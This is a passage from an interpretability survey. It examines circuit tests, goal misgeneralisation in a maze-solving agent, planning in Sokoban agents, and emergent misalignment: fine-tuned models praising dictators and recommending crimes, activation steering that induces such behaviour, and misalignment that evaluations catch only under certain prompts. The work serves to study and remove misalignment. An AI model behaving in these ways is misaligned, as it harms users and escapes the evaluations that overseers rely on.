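- In the bracket circuit, they merged a few nodes that seemed to duplicate each other and adjusted the remaining ones to compensate. Some redundancy evidently survives even in a sparse network.
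- In more complex tasks, a single concept was often spread over several nodes that also did other things.
- The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody can train a leading model this way.

A compact circuit is also not necessarily the only one. In the logic-gate networks, choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation.

### Testing what the components mean

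Gao and colleagues say that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence in their circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing. Besides testing which components matter, as a keep test does, causal scrubbing tests the researcher's account of what those components represent.

If the neuron whose sign is supposed to indicate the type of quotation mark contributes nothing else, its value on one program should work as well as its value on any other program with the same type of mark. The researcher replaces the value with one from such a program, chosen at random. The researcher then works back to the start of the network, doing the same for the components that feed into the neuron and each time drawing from inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation get values from arbitrary inputs. If performance holds up,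 the explanation has accounted for the information that the network uses.

A keep test is more lenient than causal scrubbing because the components inside the circuit still compute everything they normally do. If the neuron also carried the length of the string, and the model used it, the circuit would still pass the keep test, but causal scrubbing would mix up the lengths and performance would fall. Signal strength matters in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that some of their nodes carry information in how active they are, so an explanation that covers only when a node is on or off would be incomplete.

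Causal scrubbing could rule out many of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted. For example, the neuron discussed earlier outputs 0.5 when one input is 1 and 0.9 when both are, so calling it an OR gate implies that 0.5 and 0.9 are interchangeable. If a later neuron uses the difference between them to compute XOR, swapping them will cause errors. But a stricter test does not guarantee a unique answer. The algorithm-first search already swapped activations between inputs, and 159 matches still passed perfectly.

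### Circuits that change with the wording

Even with a better test, the result will depend on the prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate the variation that comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind from the variation that comes from rewording them. They reduced the first by scoring edges more accurately, so some of the disagreement between searches is measurement error. Their circuits were at least as similar across different samples of prompts as those from EAP-IG, a standard method, and often more similar.

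Even with better scoring, circuits still differed between prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which followed several templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and on two other tasks, including name completion.

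In the logic-gate networks, many circuits explained the same behaviour on the same inputs. Here the inputs differ, and the model may process them differently. Different structure alone doesn't prove this, since the copying study's circuits also differed in structure but turned out to be interchangeable. Those circuits shared over a third of their edges, though, so near-zero overlap between templates is stronger evidence of different processing. Running one template's circuit on the other's prompts would test whether these circuits are interchangeable too.

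Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse training would help, because a model with fewer connections might have to use one circuit for every wording. They found no strong evidence that it helped. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, because people can phrase the task in unlimited ways and researchers can test only some of them.

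## Finding the goal of a maze-solving network

The choice of inputs matters even more when researchers look for a goal instead of a single behaviour. Two goals can lead to the same actions in every training situation, so researchers can tell them apart only in situations where the actions differ. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with this ambiguity in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They looked for where the network represents its goal, then tried to redirect the network by editing activations there.

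### Cheese in the top right corner

The network controls a mouse in a maze. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Langosco and colleagues trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by reinforcement learning, in which a network acts by trial and error and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ended the episode.

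Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks. For the one that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the cheese and going to that corner were almost the same thing. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others. This is goal misgeneralisation: the network can still find its way through mazes, but it sometimes heads for something other than the intended goal. (Evan Hubinger suggested a task of this kind in 2019, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a newer version to study how to reduce the problem.)

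The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

Three distances together predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would go for the cheese. The most useful was the distance from the cheese to the corner, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

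### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has a convolutional architecture, which is designed for processing images. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the image. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total, and everything the later layers compute depends on them.

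Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how the channels changed. In channel 55, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. They went through all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that followed the cheese.

A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting what the mouse does, so testing its effect still required an intervention. Choosing channels by eye could also miss some that encode the location in a less obvious pattern.

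### Activations from another maze

In their first intervention, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze and left the other 117 channels unchanged. If the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved.

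They tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most likely action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The first figure comes from a remove test with resample ablation. It could not have reached 100 per cent, because the new location sometimes requires the same turn as the old one. To judge how close 40 per cent is to the full effect, we would need to know how often the action changes when the cheese itself moves.

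The second figure comes from a check on what the channels carry, in the style of causal scrubbing. A control experiment makes the result look weaker. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over 30 mazes, both for the 11 channels and for 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
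| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the location of the cheese differed. Even for them, the change with the cheese in the same place was 70 per cent as large as the change with the cheese in a random place, so they evidently carry other information that affects the mouse. Mini and colleagues had expected a clearer result, but they point out that an average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares.

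### Setting a single activation

Mini and colleagues next tried to send the mouse to a target they chose. They set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to the target. This often drew the mouse towards the target, even when there was real cheese elsewhere in the maze.

To measure the effect, they took the cheese out of the maze and targeted each square in turn. The score for a square is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead straight to it:

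score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t).

Here t is the number of steps and p₁ is the probability that the mouse takes the first step correctly. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. These scores are probabilities per step, so for a square ten steps away, 0.647 means a 1.3 per cent chance of walking there without a wasted move, and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent. The mouse can still arrive after a wasted move, so its chance of getting there eventually is higher.

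This is a restore test, since the edit supplies a cheese signal in a maze that contains no cheese. Unlike in an ordinary restore test, the values are artificial. Real cheese produces activations of about 0.6 in channel 55. Mini and colleagues inserted a value roughly nine times as large, and they tuned the size of the edits to make them work well. The results show that later layers respond to a strong signal in these channels, but not that the usual signal would be enough.

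The edit raised the chance of reaching target squares throughout the maze, but it worked best near the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

The third intervention changed the whole layer. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, with the mouse at its starting square, and recorded the difference:

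cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then subtracted this vector from all 128 channels wherever the mouse was in the maze. This is guaranteed to work at the starting square, where the subtraction gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. It might not work at other squares, because the activations also depend on the mouse's position.

The subtraction lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes. This remove test was much more successful than replacing the 11 channels, but it gives little evidence of where in the layer the information about the cheese is. All of that information has to pass through these 128 channels, so removing it from all of them should stop the mouse from finding the cheese, whichever channels carry it.

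Adding the cheese vector made no difference. Perhaps the layer already has a clear signal for the cheese, and strengthening it adds nothing.

Turner, a member of the team, also made a "top-right vector", which had the opposite pattern of effects to the cheese vector. The team altered a maze so that the mouse could get further into the corner, then recorded how the activations changed. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. The signal can therefore promote corner-seeking without being necessary for it, like one input to an OR gate. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

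### The missing keep test

Mini and colleagues never ran a keep test on the 11 channels. Completely ablating the other 117 would be an unfair test because it could also remove information about the walls, which the mouse needs to navigate. A better test would replace the activations of those 117 channels with their values from the same maze without cheese. If the mouse still went to the cheese, the 11 channels would be sufficient to guide it there.

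Because all 128 channels are in one layer, none of them takes another's output as input. This keep test is therefore the same experiment as a restore test that starts with an empty maze and copies in the 11 channels from the maze with cheese. The edits to an empty maze came close to this, but used artificial values. Real cheese may have worked better because other channels also track it, as Mini and colleagues believe, or because one large activation per channel is a poor imitation of the real pattern. Copying the real activations would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does this, we can't place the 11 channels in the table of four outcomes from the section on gates.

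Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They use "redundant" to mean that several channels track the same cheese. A stronger kind of redundancy would require showing that some of the channels can guide the mouse without the others. "Distributed" means that the information is spread across many channels, probably including some outside the 11. "Retargetable" means that editing the representation sends the mouse somewhere else.

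A representation of the goal can be retargetable without being the only one. Suppose the 11 channels and some unknown group of channels each push the mouse towards the cheese with a strength of 3. If an edit makes the 11 channels push towards another square with a strength of 6, the mouse goes to that square, because the unknown group's push towards the cheese is weaker. But if the researcher removes the 11 channels instead, the unknown group still takes the mouse to the cheese. The successful edit shows that the 11 channels influence the mouse, but it doesn't show how many other channels do too.

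### Knowing where the cheese is and going there

It is also unclear whether these channels represent a goal or only the location of the cheese. A network trained to avoid cheese would need the same information, and editing it would redirect that network too, but in the opposite direction.

The cheese vector fits this second reading. Subtracting it often made the mouse behave exactly as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector had represented a general attraction to cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding it might have strengthened the attraction. The attraction may lie in how the later layers turn the cheese's location into a movement.

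*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, where several channels correspond to directions of movement. Channel 121, for example, is highly active when the way to the cheese is up. With the cheese in the training region, the cheese was almost certainly up when its total activation was above 30. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time when the total was above 30, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

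The project then zeroed channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. The channel is presumably useful in the training mazes, where moving up is usually correct. A remove test could therefore class it as helping or hindering the search, depending on where the researcher puts the cheese. Calling it either a cheese channel or a corner channel would be misleading.

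Zeroing 16 important channels in the same layer changed the action probabilities a lot in one test maze, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This could mean that other channels also carry the directions. But according to the project, some of the 16 are never close to zero in normal use, so zeroing them is a poor test.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

More recent studies have looked for plans, which are easier to check than goals because a researcher can compare them with what the agent later does. Two of these studies use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

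Both studied a type of network called DRC, which keeps a memory from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times per move. Nobody programmed it to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction.

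To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They used the directions the probes had learned to edit the activations in two ways at once. One edit marked the squares on the short route as never to be used, and the other marked the start of the long route with the correct direction of movement. Depending on the layer, this made the agent take the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels and push a box along it in 56 to 81 per cent. Edits based on random probes succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of levels for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's.

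The first edit works like a remove test on the existing plan, and the second like a restore test for a new plan. When Bush and colleagues used only the second, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's path than for the boxes' routes. So writing in a new plan was less effective while the old one was still there. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans the boxes' routes differently.

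In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran tests that amount to a remove test and a keep test on the same set of channels. They inspected all 96 channels in their network's memory and labelled 59 as path channels, which are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The other 37 mostly represent the next move or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

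Before each update, they set the chosen channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute them from a single observation. The channels could still take part in short calculations but could not carry a plan from one move to the next. The table shows how much this lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved.

| Channels that lost their memory | Number | Fall in the solve rate |
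|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The first row is a remove test on the path channels. The last row is a remove test on all the other channels, so it is also a keep test on the path channels. The middle row shows that the number of channels that lost their memory does not fully explain the difference. The network kept 89.5 per cent of its solve rate with only the path channels' memory intact, and 42.4 per cent with only the other channels' memory intact. For any pass mark between these two figures, the path channels' memory is both sufficient and necessary.

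This is much better evidence of location than we have for the maze network, although it concerns only where the agent stores its plan between moves. The agent can probably solve easier levels by working out a new plan at every move, so the 42.4 per cent doesn't have to come from a second store.

Each direction has several path channels, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not think they are all redundant. Information can spread only one square per convolution, so copies in several layers let a plan grow faster. Some channels also hold moves up to about ten steps away, while others hold later ones. The agent needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

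### Control and storage in different places

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move, and counted how often this worked across 10,000 moves.

| Channels or directions edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Directions found by probes for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
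| Directions found by probes for agent movement | 20.7% |

Editing the channels in the first row gives almost complete control over the agent, but these channels are among the 37 whose memory hardly matters. They contain only the next move, which the network has already computed from the plan in other channels. A researcher who looked for the plan by finding which edits steer the agent best would have picked the wrong channels. The same could be true of channel 55 in the maze network, since steering shows only that the channel is somewhere on the path from the image to the action.

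The agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing one. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes do worse than the channels because the probes also pick up activations that correlate with the plan but don't affect the agent's choice.

The agent usually chooses the shorter of two routes, but this preference does not seem to be stored in any channel. The training reward fell by 0.1 for every step. To investigate the preference, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partial plans in its memory, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of seven. The agent chose the longer route when both plans were two squares short of the target, but chose the shorter route when the long plan was three squares short and the short plan was two.

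The agent apparently prefers whichever plan reaches the target more easily. This is usually the shorter plan, because plans grow one square at a time. The preference comes from how the network extends plans and how competing plans suppress each other. Ablating channels one by one could disrupt this process, but it would not reveal a place where the agent stores the rule "shorter is better".

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four other networks of the same design. Their explanation is still incomplete. For instance, they can't predict when the agent will leave one box to work on another. They also caution that other types of network may plan differently.

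### A language model on a grid

The same kind of search has so far found much less in a language-model agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved towards a goal on a grid. The researchers made versions of its journeys with either the agent or the goal in a different place, then copied activations between versions one layer at a time. The model's next action did not change in any of 456 runs.

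The model may still represent the goal. Changing one layer may not be enough because the goal's position is available in several layers at once, or because later layers read it again from the text. Patching several layers together would test both possibilities. The researchers also ran a control in which the right action stayed the same, and the model's action never changed in 144 runs. This adds little, because patching had no effect in the main experiment either.

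## Removing misalignment learned in fine-tuning

Nobody can inspect the maze network as it was just before it acquired its attraction to the corner. But researchers can create something like a value in a language model with one short round of extra training, and keep a copy of the model from before. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the new model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

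Emergent misalignment occurs when extra training (fine-tuning) on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Insecure code has this effect, as does bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone does not explain it.

Having the model from both before and after fine-tuning makes the tests easier to design. A researcher can test sufficiency in the original model, which lacks the misaligned disposition, and necessity in the fine-tuned one. When ablating a component in the fine-tuned model, the researcher can also use that component's output in the original model as a natural replacement value.

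In most of these studies, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The questions, judges and thresholds vary, so misalignment rates from different studies are not comparable.

### Adding and removing one direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, ran both tests on a single direction in the residual stream. They compared a fine-tuned model's average activations on its misaligned and aligned answers:

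v = mean activation on misaligned answers − mean activation on aligned answers.

If h is the residual stream and u is v scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

adding: h becomes h + αv

removing: h becomes h − (h · u)u.

The researcher chooses the strength, α. Removal leaves the stream with no component along v.

Adding the direction made the original model misaligned, and removing it made many fine-tuned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the models had converged on a similar representation of misalignment.

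They also examined the trained weights of their smallest misaligned model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with nine rank-1 adapters. Each adapter computes a single number from its input and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to its output, while the original weights stay the same. Six of the nine adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and two only to misalignment on the topic of the training data. One direction in the activations can therefore reflect the combined effects of several adapters with different functions.

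A single direction may also miss part of the change. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, fine-tuning one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but vectors derived from that layer's adapter only partly reproduced the misalignment in the original model.

Adding v is a restore test with an artificial value, like the edits that drew the maze-solving mouse to a chosen square. Removing v is a remove test, but setting the signal to zero may not return it to its original level, a problem discussed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Neither intervention is a keep test. A direction could pass both tests because information from many sources passes through it on the way to the answer.

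### Ten features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied name completion, looked for the change in GPT-4o itself. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of a middle layer into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, on average, across nine misaligned versions of the model.

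Next they added each feature to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Because the team chose the ten features by adding them, subtracting them was a more independent test. Subtraction lowered misalignment both in models fine-tuned on insecure code and in models fine-tuned on bad advice. But subtracting a multiple of a feature can push its signal below the normal level, so a drop in misalignment does not show that the feature was causing the misalignment.

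In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers extracted a direction for honesty from the original Llama-3.3-70B and added it to a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the steering method. The fine-tuned model had also become less honest, so honesty may be part of what changed. But the direction came from a model that gave no misaligned answers in the same test, and reducing misalignment with it doesn't make it the misalignment direction.

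The case for the toxic persona feature is stronger because its activity also rose during fine-tuning, and the size of the rise separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. However, when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active even though the model scored zero for misalignment.

The ten features also have different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly found that an overall misalignment rate can hide which behaviours have changed. Removing a direction could therefore halve the rate by eliminating one kind of bad answer while leaving another unchanged.

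Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make that advice more likely, and this strengthens their other habits too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes misalignment as a loss of learned alignment. In its experiments, the late-layer activations of misaligned models drifted back towards those of the base model, which had not had alignment training.

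If the second account is right, removing a misalignment direction compensates for something missing. But the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. The OpenAI team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Several different vectors can each induce misalignment. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* compared four vectors found separately in Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. All four made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely, but their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.22 to 0.37. Random vectors in a 5,120-dimensional space would have similarities near zero, so the four are related but point in different directions.

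*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem for five other traits in two models. Many distinct vectors changed behaviour in the same way, so changing behaviour by adding a vector did not show which direction represented the trait.

A toy example shows why, and why removal can give a different answer. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and later layers read the misalignment signal only from the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.32. The table shows the signal after each intervention.

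| Vector | Added to (0, 0) | Removed from (1, 0) | Removed from (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Both vectors produce the signal equally well. Removing the second one from a fine-tuned model in state (1, 0) eliminates only a tenth of the signal, because most of the vector lies in a dimension that doesn't affect it. In state (1, −1), the same removal strengthens the signal. The model's component along the vector is negative there, so deleting it increases the first number.

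Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, give a reason to expect misalignment to involve several related directions. Features in a language model overlap, so fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens others in proportion to their similarity to it. On this account, misalignment spreads through a cluster of features and need not have its own direction.

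### Directions from advice and from code

Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suspected that the similarity came from the shared advice format. They rewrote some advice datasets as code and some code datasets as advice, preserving the content, and compared the directions from the resulting models.

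| Base model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
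| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28 per cent.

The toy example shows one way this could happen, although Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. They report no comparison with a random direction, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a direction from one misaligned model will reliably remove misalignment from any other.

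The features in GPT-4o did work both on models trained on code and on models trained on advice. The difference may come from the models, but the selection method also matters. The OpenAI team averaged over nine fine-tuned models, which favours features that many datasets share, whereas a direction from one model also includes whatever is specific to its dataset.

Li and colleagues also question whether fine-tuning gives a model a general evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Models simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. A removal test on questions far from the training data would therefore have less misalignment to remove.

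### Reverting five attention heads

A misalignment direction describes what the activations contain, but not which components put it there. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the direction to attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied each head's output from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activations along the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models.

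The remove test replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs for those heads on the same text. For comparison, the same replacement was made in ten random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With five random heads reverted | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
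| With the top five heads reverted | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Shift towards the direction when the original model receives the top five heads' outputs | 22% | 48% | 52% |

The last row, calculated from average measurements, gives the shift as a share of the full difference between the two models at layer 23. This is a restore test on the direction, and it does not show how often the original model would give misaligned answers. Still, both tests suggest that the five heads explain much less in the medical model than in the other two.

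Some misalignment remained in every model. It could come from the MLPs or any of the other heads, since the fine-tuning had changed those too and the search covered only heads before layer 23. The rates are based on only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between fine-tuned models and measured how likely each model was to give a fixed set of bad answers. On average, the replacements had 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the model's own outputs. The heads therefore have similar effects in all three models. But all three models were fine-tuned on advice, so the test doesn't cover insecure code, where Li and colleagues found the direction to be different.

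### Removal during training and afterwards

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a subspace, or small set of directions, for each of four topics. These subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones, and the code subspace overlapped substantially with those for the advice topics.

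This result differs from the one for Olmo, but the two studies compared different things. Here the directions came from prompting a model before any fine-tuning, and Nadaf's published misaligned models were all trained on advice.

Nadaf then removed or added the subspace at several stages.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune normally | 27.7% | |
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
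| Remove it only after fine-tuning | 36% fewer | 2% more with a random subspace |
| Keep weight updates out of the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% without the restriction |
| Add it to the original model at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |

Nadaf calls the subspace necessary and sufficient, but whether it appears necessary depends on when it is removed. Removing it throughout training prevented misalignment from forming. The same removal after misalignment had formed left about two-thirds of it in place, either because the misalignment had other routes to the output or because the intervention was too weak. A researcher who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the subspace accounts for only about a third of the misalignment.

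Even the complete prevention of misalignment is hard to interpret, because the model's success at giving bad advice on the training topic also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all, which would have left nothing to generalise. The random subspace used as a control had the same number of dimensions but may have carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it may have disrupted the model less.

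The 45.4 per cent is higher than the fine-tuned model's own rate, which suggests a stronger push than fine-tuning gives. Greater strength does not always produce more misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the measured misalignment of Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.32 per cent at a strength of 1 to 37.38 per cent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Nadaf saw a similar decline at high strengths and found that few of the answers were still coherent enough to count. If adding a direction at one strength fails to produce misalignment, that is therefore weak evidence that the direction is insufficient.

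Locating the subspace in the activations did not show where it was in the weights. When Nadaf edited it out of the weights of a fine-tuned model, bringing the misalignment back took no larger dose. About 97 per cent of the subspace had reappeared within the directions the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf tested only one way of translating activation directions into weights, and others might work better.

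The method of removal also matters during training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, removed a persona direction throughout fine-tuning in two other sizes of Qwen2.5, and misalignment fell. When they instead subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent in a 7B model, whereas subtracting a random direction lowered it. They suggest that the subtraction pushed the signal below zero and that the model learned to compensate during training. The result comes from one training run per condition.

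### Training around a blocked set of features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) separated the narrow behavior taught in fine-tuning from its broader effects. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on bad financial advice and found 20 features in layer 20 that induced misalignment when steered one way and reduced it when steered the other. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the misaligned direction.

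Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 per cent and a very strong one to 2.8 per cent, but the strong one also made 12 per cent of answers incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from six other kinds of bad training data. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent, while the models still gave nearly as much bad advice on the training topic. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

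With more rounds of training, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- **The features had changed their meaning.** The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed layer 20 well, which makes this less likely.
- **Later layers had found a way around the block.** Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so changes there were not necessary.
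- **Other features in layer 20 had taken over.** A new search found more features that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept the rate lower.

They also replaced the whole state of layer 20 with the original model's state at each word of the answer, which eliminated the misalignment. The misalignment therefore still depended on information passing through that layer, but 20 features were too few to contain all of that information.

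The hydra effect occurs within a single run of a network with fixed weights. Here, the replacement developed through more training, so a remove test on the first model could not have found it. The 20 features were necessary for most of the misalignment that one round of training produced, but longer training could produce misalignment without them.

### Misalignment under other prompts

Further training can also appear to remove a model's misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score dropped to 0.1 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports rapid recoveries in its models, but traces them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

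Further training may also appear to remove misalignment only under some prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they told it to write its answers as Python strings, a format resembling the insecure code, the rate rose tenfold, but only to 0.41 per cent.

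The difference was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when it had to answer as a Python string. They also revisited Betley and colleagues' comparison, in which the user wants insecure code for teaching. A GPT-4.1 model trained on those examples seemed aligned until the questions mentioned an educational purpose. Then 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, though GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

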